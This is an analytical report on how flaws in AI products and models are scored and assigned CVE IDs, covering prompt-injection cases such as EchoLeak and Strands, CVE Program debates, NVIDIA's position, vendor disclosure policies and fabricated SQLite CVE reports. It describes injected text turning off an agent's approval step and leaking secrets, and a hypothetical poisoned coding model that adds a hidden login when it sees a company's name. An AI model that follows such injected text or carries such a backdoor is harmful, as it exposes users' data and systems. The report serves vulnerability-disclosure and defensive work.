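Microsoft and the NVD agree that EchoLeak was easy to exploit over a network, required no account or click, and exposed a lot of confidential data. They disagree about "scope", which is whether an attack on one component harms something outside that component's control. Microsoft, unlike the NVD, judged that it did, which alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6 under the CVSS 3.1 formula. The rest of the gap between their scores comes from Microsoft's judgement that the attacker could also alter some data.

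Both answers on scope are defensible. The malicious text exploited Copilot, but the secrets came from the employee's mailbox and files, which could count as separate systems. They could also count as within Copilot's control, because it had permission to read them. The same question will arise for almost any assistant that can search a company's other systems, and the answer can move a flaw from "high" to "critical".

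GitLab and the NVD gave the GitLab flaw similar severity scores because their disagreements about it partly cancel out. CERT.dk's *fkie_cve-2024-3303* (2025), a copy of the NVD data, shows that GitLab considered the attack difficult but thought it could seriously damage data integrity, while the NVD considered it easy and saw no effect on integrity. Combining GitLab's rating for difficulty with the NVD's for integrity would give a score of 4.8, and the opposite combination would give 7.3. The NVD's integrity rating fits the published description better, since the description mentions only reading a private issue.

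GitLab's later leak scored 3.5, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025). The person who found it wrote in the bug report on GitLab that it could leak "any sensitive reference" but chose a low rating for confidentiality "for now". The published score uses the same low rating. A high rating would have raised the score to 5.7, the same as the NVD's score for the earlier leak.

Another problem is that the two CVSS versions rank Amazon's flaws in opposite orders. Under version 3.1, Kiro Web's flaw scores 8.8 and the Strands flaw 8.1, while under version 4.0 they score 7.5 and 9.2. Amazon rated the Strands attack as more complex than the Kiro Web attack in version 3.1. In version 4.0, which has a separate metric for conditions that must already be in place, it rated the two attacks as equally difficult. The remaining difference was that the Kiro Web attack needed some action from the user, while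 Amazon judged that the Strands attack needed none.

That judgement is questionable. Lutra Security's *Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools* (2026) reports that Amazon gave the earlier Strands flaw a version 4.0 score of 7.5. The answers behind that score differ from those behind the 9.2 only on user action. Yet in both attacks, malicious text reaches an agent and turns off an approval step. If one attack needs someone to set the agent to work on that text, the other seems to as well.

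A second score would help, but NIST may not provide one because it now analyses only selected flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-78379 Detail* (2026) had no NIST score on the day Amazon published its score of 9.2. CISA does add its own assessment to the records, rating technical impact as either "partial" or "total". It rated all four flaws "total", although they range from the leak of a private GitLab issue to running any code on an agent's computer.

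OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. In its 2025 draft, version 0.5, an assessor rates ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictability. Each feature gets 0, 0.5 or 1, for a total of up to 10. The method averages this total with the flaw's CVSS score, then multiplies the result by a factor of at most 1 that reflects whether attackers have exploited the flaw.

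The main change is that the score depends on which agent has the flaw. The Strands flaw has a CVSS score of 9.2. In an agent whose features total 6, the average is 7.6, and in one with the full 10 it is 9.6. This makes sense for a toolkit that some developers use for simple assistants and others for agents that run unattended. But averaging oddly lowers the score of a flaw in an agent with a low feature total, even if the flaw still lets a stranger run any code on the agent's computer. The method also rates the agent's general unpredictability, not how often a particular attack works, so an attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can get the same score as one that almost always succeeds.

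### No attempts counted, and few models named

None of the four records gives an attack success rate or the number of attempts. The closest thing is the CVSS rating for attack complexity. Under the CVSS 3.1 specification, "low" complexity means that an attacker can expect "repeatable success". Microsoft, the NVD and Amazon each rated at least one of these attacks "low", but a reader cannot tell whether they had seen it work in 5 attempts out of 100 or in 95.

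For CWE-1427, the CWE programme recommends running the same test case several times, and testing again whenever a developer uses a new model or updates the weights. Following this advice would produce the information missing from the CVE records: how many attempts were made, how many succeeded and which model was used.

How much a missing success rate matters depends on how the flaw was fixed. It hardly matters for Strands, because the update closed the route for every model. A rate would at most have helped users decide how urgently to install the update. For EchoLeak, a rate measured before May 2025 would show how reliable the attack was, which outsiders can no longer measure. The bigger problem is that nobody outside Microsoft can check how well Copilot now resists a reworded email.

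The missing model version matters most for Kiro Web, because Amazon linked that flaw to particular models. If Amazon adds another model to the service, the record's dates and list of models will not show customers whether anyone has tested the new model against the same attack.

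## The CVE Program's debate over numbering flaws in models

All four of those prompt-injection records list an application or toolkit, not a model, as the affected product. The CVE Program has discussed since 2024 whether a model could be listed instead. The program's Board, about two dozen people from security companies, software suppliers and government agencies, approves the rules for assigning CVE IDs. It has not ruled models out, but it does not appear to have published detailed guidance on them.

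### A survey and a playbook

In spring 2024, after the VulnCon security conference, Board members held a workshop where participants sorted examples of AI failures and checked them against a draft of new rules. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), they saw "no reason that we cannot assign CVE IDs" to vulnerabilities in large language models. The notes do not list the examples, and the conclusion does not specify which failures count as vulnerabilities.

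In June the CVE Program's Board decided to set up a temporary working group. By August a few informal meetings had become regular ones, and someone pointed out that the Board had never voted to form the group, so the Board asked for a charter. The August notes list four topics. Flaws in AI tools seemed straightforward. The group was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, and whether it mattered if someone used a product trained on medical conditions to answer business questions. It also had to work out how to record versions of a service that changes every day or more often. The notes suggest treating this like the similar problem with cloud services.

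Erick Galinkin and Scott Lawler reported on the group's progress at a workshop for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) that October. One question was whether a model that writes insecure code should get a CVE ID. Because the same model can also write secure code, answering that might require statistics. According to the CVE Program's notes (2024), a poor response does not get a CVE ID, but a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy might. The notes also describe developers as generally not specific about what their models will refuse to generate, which makes a violation hard to establish.

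By December the group had 30 members and had written a survey about which AI problems were "CVE-able", covering members' opinions and specific cases in which they would assign an ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2024) record one Board member's worry that outside organisations would decide this if the program didn't. The survey produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) from 22 January. The minutes include neither the questions nor any figures, so it is unclear whether members disagreed about models in general or only about the hardest cases. They may also have understood the questions differently, since the group was still working out how to distinguish a model from a system, an architecture and a set of parameters.

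The group then began a playbook for deciding when an AI flaw should get a CVE ID. It planned to review a first draft in May 2025, along with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE Records (CVE Program, 2025). Such tags would make these flaws easier to count. Without them, Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of several AI agents to pick out the AI-related records from 2021 to 2025. The program's current rules do not describe a tag for AI.

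The playbook's first draft was delayed until July, and the Board saw a draft on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the playbook was meant for organisations releasing products that contain AI. It focused on prompt injection and on bugs in which loading a model file runs an attacker's code. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities clearly from weaknesses and exploits.

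Fourteen months later, the program does not seem to have published the playbook in either form. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), from three weeks after the Board saw the draft, record no session on it. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI, which dealt with the large number of reports about ordinary software from people using AI to look for bugs. The program has also designed a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies would assign CVE IDs to flaws they discover in other suppliers' products. A CNA that receives a report about a model still has to work from the general rules.

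### The rules that decide a case

The current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability first covers exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, it continues with conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". It is unclear whether this second half explains the first or widens the definition. If it only explains the first half, a chatbot that describes how to make a poison has no vulnerability, because the answer doesn't harm anyone's data or computer. If it widens the definition, the chatbot might have one, provided that the developer's ban on such answers counts as a security policy.

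Several other rules favour assigning an ID. A CNA must not base its decision only on the type of technology, and the rules give AI as an example, so it can't refuse an ID just because the flaw is in a model. If the supplier considers something a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, whereas the 2020 rules that Spring and colleagues examined required them to. A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an ID so that people have a name for the "Vulnerability-like" issue. The rules provide no separate series for AI, so it would be an ordinary CVE ID.

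Under one CVE Program rule, however, getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or blocking attacks should not normally count as a vulnerability. The exceptions include a method that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in its implementation. The 2024 version had a different exception, for a product that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The Cylance bypass would be a difficult case under the current rules because malware detection is inherently imperfect, but Cylance's owner called the bypass a vulnerability.

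The CNA with the first chance to assign a CVE ID to a flaw is often the supplier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign the ID. An AI company therefore cannot veto a CVE ID for a public flaw in its model, but whoever reported the flaw has to convince the Root. If the flaw is not yet public, someone who disagrees with the company's finding of "no vulnerability" has to use the program's dispute process.

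The counting rules depend mainly on what someone could fix separately.

| Situation | CVE IDs |
| --- | --- |
| A supplier could fix each of two flaws without fixing the other | One each |
| Nobody is sure whether the two flaws have separate fixes | One in total |
| Several products share the same vulnerable code | One in total |
| Several products have the flaw but do not share the code, or nobody is sure | One per product |
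| Several products use a function or standard that has no secure way of being used | One in total |

A programmer can usually tell from the code of ordinary software whether two bugs need separate fixes, but the developer of a model may have to retrain it to find out. Two jailbreaks might both stop working after the same round of training, or one might still work. Until the model is retrained, they share one ID under the rule for unclear cases. If the training only partly works, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may keep the old ID or assign a new one for what remains.

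The rules also do not specify whether a model's weights count as code. If weights do count, a flaw in a model that a hundred applications use gets one CVE ID; otherwise, it could get a separate ID for each application.

### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA makes AI chips and software frameworks and releases its own models. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* divides most proposed CVE IDs for models into three groups. The first covers bugs in the software that loads or serves the model. The second covers tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply-chain security, such as checks on where a file came from. The third covers statistical behaviour, including bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to misleading inputs. NVIDIA thinks application developers have to plan for this behaviour and that it falls outside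 CVE's definition of a vulnerability.

NVIDIA's main analogy is between a model and a database. If a website passes visitors' text to its database without checking it, an attacker can use carefully worded queries to extract private data one bit at a time. The flaw is in the website, because the database is working as designed. NVIDIA sees an application that gives strangers unrestricted access to a model as similar to the website.

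NVIDIA proposes two tests for a CVE ID. The first is whether the model has failed at its "intended inference function" in a way that violates a security property, where inference means running a trained model to get an output. The second is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. An ID that only restates an attack that works on all models would fail the second test. NVIDIA expects almost every case to fail both tests.

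The Proofpoint and Strands cases support this view, because neither fix changed a model. NVIDIA's own example is a model file that runs hidden code when someone opens it. Switching to a safer file format removes the danger, so the CVE ID belongs to the framework that reads the file.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models whose training data an attacker has poisoned to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). The resulting weights are a specific file that people can track, so such a model "may warrant CVE-level tracking", although NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks are often a better way to handle it.

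### Why a model might need its own number

NVIDIA's first test is hard to reconcile with its exception. It classes leaks and jailbreaks as normal operation because the model "applies its parameters as trained", but a backdoored model does too. To call the backdoor a failure, NVIDIA has to compare the model's behaviour with what its developer wanted. By that standard, a model that recites a customer's password has also failed. Ordinary bugs have to be judged by the same standard, since curl ran its faulty code exactly as written.

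The database analogy is also limited, because programmers have known for decades how to reliably keep a website visitor's text separate from the site's database commands, but nobody has an equally reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in the text it reads. An application can restrict what a model can reach, which works well for agents but doesn't help much if the harm is in the answer itself. Someone who downloads the weights can also avoid those restrictions by running the model without any application that its developer controls.

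The second test is better because it keeps out records that would only note that a model is vulnerable to a well-known attack. Such general weaknesses belong in CWE, as several people at CERT/CC argued about gradient descent. However, a flaw of a common type can still need its own CVE ID. Out-of-bounds reads are very common, but the one in curl got an ID because it was a specific flaw in particular versions of curl. The equivalent question for a model is whether it has a flaw that other models, or other versions of the same model, lack. Apple's Face ID flaws pass this test because Apple fixed each one by improving the models in a particular version of iOS.

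The strongest argument for numbering concerns models that many products share. A hundred companies might build on the same downloadable model, whose weights contain a fault. If CVE IDs belong only to applications, each company may publish its own record, or none at all. Another company considering the model would then search for it by name and find nothing. Administrators had a similar problem with the dozen names for phf. CVE already has a procedure for shared software libraries. A supplier CNA that learns of a flaw in someone else's component must notify the component's supplier and, if that supplier is a CNA, let it assign the ID first.

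*No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, argues that when each researcher describes the same data poisoning method differently, defenders find it harder to write detections and set deadlines for repairs. That is a good reason for shared names, but a method that works on many models is a technique, so a catalogue of techniques would suit it better than CVE.

NVIDIA also argues that CVE is for "discrete, fixable weaknesses". The CVE rules partly support this, since they use separate fixes to count vulnerabilities, but they also instruct CNAs to assign an ID whether or not a fix is available. An ID for an unpatched flaw can still be useful, because a company can avoid the model or stop giving it confidential files.

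### A poisoned open-weight model

An attacker could plant examples in the training data of a coding model whose weights anyone can download, so that the model works normally until a certain company's name appears in the prompt, and then adds a hidden login to the code it writes. This would threaten the integrity of that company's software, and the attacker could use the login to get in. The answer to both of NVIDIA's tests is yes if "intended" means what the developer intended. The CVE rules allow but do not require a CNA to treat a product that someone has modified to make it malicious as having a vulnerability, and they list backdoors as an example.

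A CVE record for a compromised weights file could be more precise than most prompt-injection records, because anyone can compare their file's hash, a short fingerprint, with the one in the record. The remedy is to delete the file and use a clean version.

Supply-chain checks are the better tool if the attacker swapped the file after the developer released it, because the replacement's hash would not match the official one. In this example, however, the model was poisoned during training, so the developer would have published the poisoned file as the official one and the check would pass. A public record is much more useful here because people can learn from it that the official file is dangerous.

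Models derived from the poisoned one complicate the numbering. People often train a downloaded model a little further and publish the result, which changes the weights and therefore the hash. The backdoor may or may not survive. If weights count as code, derived models that still contain it could share the original's CVE ID, but someone has to test each one. When nobody is sure whether two products share vulnerable code, the rules call for separate IDs, so a single act of poisoning could lead to many IDs.

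CNAs must not assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities built deliberately for education or research, so a laboratory's demonstration of a backdoored model would not get one. General-purpose malicious code is also ineligible, which would probably rule out a model that criminals trained and openly sold for crime.

### A password in the training data

Suppose a company trains a model on its customer support messages and releases the weights. Given the opening words of one message, the model sometimes reproduces the rest, including a customer's password. NVIDIA regards this as expected behaviour that the surrounding system should contain, through measures such as query monitoring and differential privacy. Query monitoring cannot help once strangers have the weights on their own computers. Differential privacy here usually means adding noise during training to limit how much any single record affects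 the model. This changes the model itself, which suggests that the flaw is at least partly in the model.

The case for a CVE ID is strong here because the password is confidential, a stranger can obtain it, and the problem is specific to this model. The model leaks the password only some of the time, but this matters little because an attacker needs to see it only once. A password that appears in one answer in a thousand will appear about a thousand times in a million attempts. With a CVE record, users would know to stop distributing that version, and the company would know to reset the password. If the model had memorised 200 passwords from the same batch of messages, one ID would probably be enough, because retraining without the batch would remove them all.

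NVIDIA's argument is much stronger against a vaguer report, such as one about membership inference, an attack that estimates whether a particular record was in the training data. The attack works to some degree on many models, and a result slightly better than guessing gives users little to act on. A model that recites a published novel is a different case because the text was never secret, although reciting it may create a copyright problem.

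### A jailbreak

Suppose a long role-playing prompt gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The answer may be very dangerous, but it gives the attacker no access to anyone's computer or data, so under the narrower reading of the definition it is a flaw but not a vulnerability. The wider reading requires a security policy, but a developer's list of forbidden topics is more naturally a safety policy.

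The rule on imperfect defences also weighs against assigning a CVE ID. It concerns methods of detecting or mitigating attacks, so it applies directly to a filter that looks for jailbreaks, and by analogy to a model's training to refuse. Both are inherently imperfect. An exception would apply if, for example, a programming mistake made the filter check only the first thousand words of a prompt. But that bug would be in the software around the model, and NVIDIA would assign it an ID too.

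The second of NVIDIA's tests is harder to apply. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so a separate ID for each model would add little information, while others work on only one version, so users could in principle learn from a record that they should move to the next. Even so, NVIDIA has the stronger argument on most jailbreaks, mainly because of CVE's purpose. People still need a way to refer to a dangerous jailbreak, but the labels "affected" and "unaffected" in a CVE Record do not suit a partial fix.

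A jailbreak could still get a CVE ID if the model's developer called it a vulnerability, because other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should then agree. If two companies' models gave the same forbidden answer to the same prompt, one failure could therefore get a CVE ID while the other did not, depending on how each company described its own model's failure.

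## What AI developers number and what they leave out

Because the supplier's view matters so much, a developer's own policy largely determines which flaws in its products get CVE IDs. OpenAI's policy, published in November 2025, covers bugs in programs that people install but excludes most problems with hosted models. Other large developers also treat jailbreaks separately from security flaws, though Microsoft and Google have committed to numbering some flaws on their own servers.

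### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products and services. Under its policy, OpenAI (2025) will generally assign a CVE ID if a flaw meets these conditions:

- Someone found it outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes.
- It could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data.
- Attackers can exploit it, and it is an important security issue.
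- It is in software that OpenAI distributes, not on OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and "policy bypasses". The company calls these safety issues and asks people to report them through other channels.

Because of the condition about who found the flaw, the policy doesn't guarantee a CVE ID for a bug that an OpenAI engineer finds in a desktop app during routine testing. Customers who haven't updated the app are in just as much danger as if an outsider had found the bug.

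OpenAI has numbered at least one case of prompt injection, which is not on the list of exclusions. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026) describes a flaw in the macOS app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Malicious text in something Codex read could make the model write an image address that contained the user's secrets. The app fetched the image automatically, which sent the secrets to the attacker, much as in EchoLeak. The repaired version, 26.527.31326, no longer loads remote images. The record doesn't name the model, which may still write such addresses. OpenAI filed the flaw under CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, so a search for the CWE type for prompt injection would miss it.

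Another record shows how OpenAI separates installed software from its servers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026), OpenAI's Atlas browser gave web pages on openai.com access to special browser functions. An attacker could exploit a cross-site scripting flaw in OpenAI's forum, which was on that domain, and use those functions to see the user's browsing history and open or close tabs. The CVE ID belongs to Atlas, and the record mentions the forum's flaw only as a means of reaching the functions. OpenAI fixed Atlas by limiting the functions to pages on chatgpt.com. The record doesn't show whether OpenAI also repaired the forum.

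### What the policy means for a hosted model

Most people use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT or an API, so the weights, hidden instructions and filters are on OpenAI's servers. A flaw in any of them is a server-side issue, whether or not it also counts as model behaviour.

If a malicious web page got ChatGPT to send a user's private files to a stranger, OpenAI would investigate this as a security flaw because it breaches confidentiality. But the company would generally not assign a CVE ID if it fixed the flaw by retraining the model or adding a filter on its servers. Similarly, if OpenAI had fixed the Codex leak by removing the image addresses on its servers, before the answers reached the app, it might have treated the leak as a server-side issue and published no record.

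The policy gives no reason for leaving out server-side flaws. The usual argument is that customers can't patch someone else's server, so there is nothing for them to do. That is true for many flaws, but a customer whose files were exposed may need to reset passwords or warn other people. A record with dates, like Kiro Web's, would help that customer. OpenAI can inform affected customers directly, but a company still choosing a supplier wouldn't get those messages. That company would also be wrong to treat a lack of CVE Records as a sign that a hosted model is secure.

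At least one flaw in OpenAI's hosted products has a CVE ID. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes CVE-2025-7021, a July 2025 flaw in Operator, a hosted agent that browses the web for its user. An attacker could display a fake full-screen interface and capture the user's login details. OpenAI published its policy four months later, and the word "generally" in it still allows exceptions.

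Other organisations also number flaws in OpenAI's products. NVD's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), which covers a flaw in the command-line version of Codex, lists MITRE as its source.

The policy is less clear about models whose weights OpenAI distributes, such as gpt-oss. If one of them output a customer's password, the leak would happen on the user's computer, so the server-side exclusion wouldn't apply. OpenAI could still decline to assign an ID by classifying the leak as model behaviour.

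### How four other developers compare

Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope covering software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Because the scope includes services, Anthropic could number flaws on its servers, but the scope doesn't show how often it will.

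Before July, other organisations numbered flaws in Anthropic's products. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* counted 39 such records by August 2026. In June, GitHub assigned a number to a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The title of the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) describes a possible data leak through Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that was pre-approved in the agent's web tool. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021*, a record of the claim that crafted file paths could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands, is labelled "Disputed".

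Anthropic excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its May 2026 bug bounty policy and gave a separate email address for reporting them. The policy governs payments to outsiders who find flaws, not the assignment of CVE IDs, but it suggests that Anthropic sorts reports much as OpenAI does.

Anthropic was working on a broad fix for ways to get around Claude Code's request for permission to run commands. In the same policy, it warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if this fix would cover them. But bypasses covered by one payment or repair may still get separate CVE IDs. Under the CVE counting rules, two bypasses that Anthropic could have fixed separately would each get an ID, even if one update stopped both.

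Microsoft appears to assign CVE IDs to more flaws in its hosted services than OpenAI does, judging by OpenAI's policy. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would assign them to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak is one such flaw. Google Cloud made a similar commitment that November. Both commitments cover only critical flaws, so a less severe leak from a hosted assistant could still go without an ID. Microsoft has also assigned a CVE ID to a model's mistake in Windows Hello, but that mistake could let an intruder log in.

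Meta, which released its Llama models with downloadable weights, assigned CVE-2024-50050 to a flaw in Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications with those models. The toolkit passed data between programs in a format that could let an attacker run code. Meta switched to a safer format, and users could install the fix without changing their model. This matches the division NVIDIA recommends between flaws in software and flaws in models.

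### What 264 vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied which flaws AI companies let outsiders report. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products by Gartner, a market research firm, then searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the web for each company's disclosure policy. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 companies (36%). Another 40% offered rewards, and the rest had an unpaid programme or just a contact address.

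Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers found 140 mentions of particular kinds of AI flaw and noted whether the company accepted reports about each. This table shows seven of these kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
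| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The companies were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that expose data than reports of flaws in a model's output, though the numbers are small and accepting a report doesn't commit a company to assigning a CVE ID. The categories also overlap. If a malicious email makes an assistant reveal private files, the flaw is both a prompt injection and a data access problem. Someone reporting it may do better to describe the exposed files first.

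Piao and colleagues class Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among nine "active supporters", which encourage AI reports and explain in detail what they want. OpenAI is in a group of eight that send AI issues to a separate channel with no rewards. The study covers policy changes up to August 2025, so it predates OpenAI's CVE policy. OpenAI has also since opened a bounty for abuse and safety risks, which runs alongside its security bounty, according to SecurityWeek.

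A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI-specific rules but had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. The 18% figure therefore understates how many companies would act on a report, though it does show how few tell researchers in advance what to expect.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of these problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the gap, because a chatbot's offensive answer is easy to report on, while companies can fix a data leak quietly. Even so, most of these companies' disclosure policies did not cover a large share of the failures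 that the public hears about.

### Reasons for leaving out model behaviour

The most common reason in the study, given by eight companies, was that the person reporting the problem had not shown enough impact. Google, for example, argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is a good reason to treat jailbreaks differently from data leaks, since a user who tricks a chatbot doesn't get into anyone else's account. But a jailbreak can still harm other people if, for example, the user gets instructions for making a poison and uses it on someone.

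Seven companies said they expected the reported behaviour from a model. This reply is reasonable for an occasional wrong answer, which users have to allow for anyway. It is less convincing if the company has told customers that its model will refuse a certain kind of request and a simple prompt gets around the refusal.

Five companies objected that outsiders' results could not be reproduced reliably. Meta's policy, for instance, excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". A company needs some way to check a report, but it could ask for an attack success rate instead of the same result every time. If an attack worked in 30 of 100 attempts, the company could run it another 100 times and compare the rates. The objection is weakest for downloadable models like Meta's, because both sides can test the same weights with the same settings.

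The hardest objection to answer is that developers can't properly repair model behaviour. Piao and colleagues report that OpenAI argued such issues are not separate vulnerabilities it can fix directly, and that Google said fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". The researchers reply that these companies seem to be selling products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly, and compare this with the software industry's old habit of releasing a product first and securing it in later versions.

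Reports of flaws that can't be completely fixed are still worth accepting, because partial fixes can make attacks much harder. Anthropic has expanded its bug bounty to find jailbreaks that its safeguards miss. OpenAI now accepts similar reports in its safety bounty. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying it may reward flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

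A company can accept a report without assigning it a public number. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track offensive or false answers through dedicated safety channels and share data with outside researchers. They don't argue that companies should treat these answers as vulnerabilities, and their request is more modest than asking for a CVE ID for every jailbreak.

Separate channels cause their own problems. If a researcher emails the same jailbreak to OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies have no public name for it, and another researcher can't easily find out that it is already known. Reports can also reach the wrong team. The Codex leak started with a model following malicious text but was fixed in the app. A company that sent every report mentioning prompt injection to its model safety staff could take longer to notice a bug that its programmers could fix quickly.

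### A pilot for flaws that AI finds

AI companies also use their models to search other people's software for bugs. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is about this work and provides no new way to number jailbreaks or other flaws in AI models.

Suppose an AI company's model finds a memory bug in a small open-source library. Under the pilot's rules, a person must validate the finding, and the company must have reproducible evidence. If the library's supplier is a CNA, the AI company may not assign the ID. If the library's security policy names another CNA, the AI company must normally work with that one. Otherwise, it contacts the maintainers and tells them they can get an ID from a CNA of their choice. It may assign one itself after 72 hours if nobody else has. It should suggest a fix where feasible. It may not assign an ID if the bug matters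 only in an unsupported or unrealistic setup.

These rules would stop another company in the pilot from using it to number a flaw in ChatGPT, because OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. The confusion is understandable, because the CVE Program describes the pilot as focusing research on "frontier labs' products and applications" that many people use, which could easily mean the AI companies' own products. In August 2026 the CVE Program's Board discussed how people were interpreting the pilot's purpose and terminology. It reaffirmed that participants must stay within the existing CNA rules and scopes, and planned a small group to look at duplicate findings and credit.

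Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official who sits on the Board, wanted AI companies to be "better represented" in the CVE program. Cerkovnik expected AI tools to make the number of reported vulnerabilities grow faster, and expected some of them to be of little value.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had recorded 37,966 candidate flaws in other people's software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed about 94% of those. Maintainers had patched only 629.

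VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical, pointing out that Anthropic's newer scanner for open-source projects leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Of 34 published reports to curl, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. These results are a good argument for the pilot's rule that a person must check each finding first. They don't contradict the 94% figure, which covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed.

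VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE IDs to Anthropic's searches, about 0.5% of all CVE IDs published in 2026 by early November. These are for bugs that Anthropic helped find in other organisations' software, whereas the 39 records that Radical Notion counted are for flaws in Anthropic's own products. Anyone who searches CVE data for "Anthropic" has to separate the two before drawing conclusions about how secure Claude is.

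## Invented and unreviewed entries in the CVE system in 2026

The AI companies in that pilot need reproducible evidence and a human check before they assign a CVE ID. MITRE requires neither for requests made through its public form, which people use when a supplier has no numbering authority of its own. In July 2026 MITRE published a batch of CVE Records, requested through this form, that described nonexistent bugs in SQLite, a small database program built into phones, browsers and many other products.

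### Line 3555 of a 2,706-line file

The records traced back to a new GitHub repository containing 55 advisories. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reported on 30 July that researchers at JFrog, a software security company, considered 54 of them fabricated. The remaining advisory described a real bug, but its details were unverified. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, counts all 55 as CVEs, but Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, says that only some had appeared on the CVE website.

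JFrog examined six of the SQLite entries closely. Each one claimed that SQLite kept using a piece of memory after giving it up, a common and often dangerous kind of bug. The researchers compiled the official code and ran the advisories' example attacks under a tool that detects memory errors. Three attacks ran as ordinary database queries. SQLite rejected the other three as malformed before it reached the code supposedly at fault. The source code contradicted the advisories as well:

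| CVE ID | Claim in the advisory | What JFrog found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-51302 | A function called exprComputeOperands misuses memory in version 3.41 | SQLite's developers only added that function in mid-2025, after version 3.41 |
| CVE-2026-51303 | Version 3.51.3 fixed the bug | The file in question is identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 |
| CVE-2026-51296 | The bug is at lines 3555 and 3575 of json.c | The file has 2,706 lines |
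| CVE-2026-51300 | The bug is at lines 1012 and 1026 of expr.c | One line is a comment and the other requests memory |

The entries were false whether or not an AI wrote the advisories, but the evidence that one did is less direct. JFrog ran the advisories through GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, and such detectors make mistakes. However, invented functions and line numbers are typical of language models.

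### How the false records spread

MITRE reserved at least two of the IDs on 7 June and published the first records on 27 July. Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE did not contact the project's developers in those seven weeks. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that assign IDs to flaws in other people's code work on the "honor system". They trust whoever requests an ID because they often lack the money or the software to test the claim. That is a fair reason for not running 55 attacks, but emailing the maintainers or looking up a line number takes much less effort.

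Other organisations copied the records quickly. Red Hat's *Bug 2507543 (CVE-2026-51302)* (2026) shows that an automatic import opened a ticket on the afternoon of 27 July. Red Hat first gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6. NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, had listed the same flaw by 29 July in *CVE-2026-51302* (2026).

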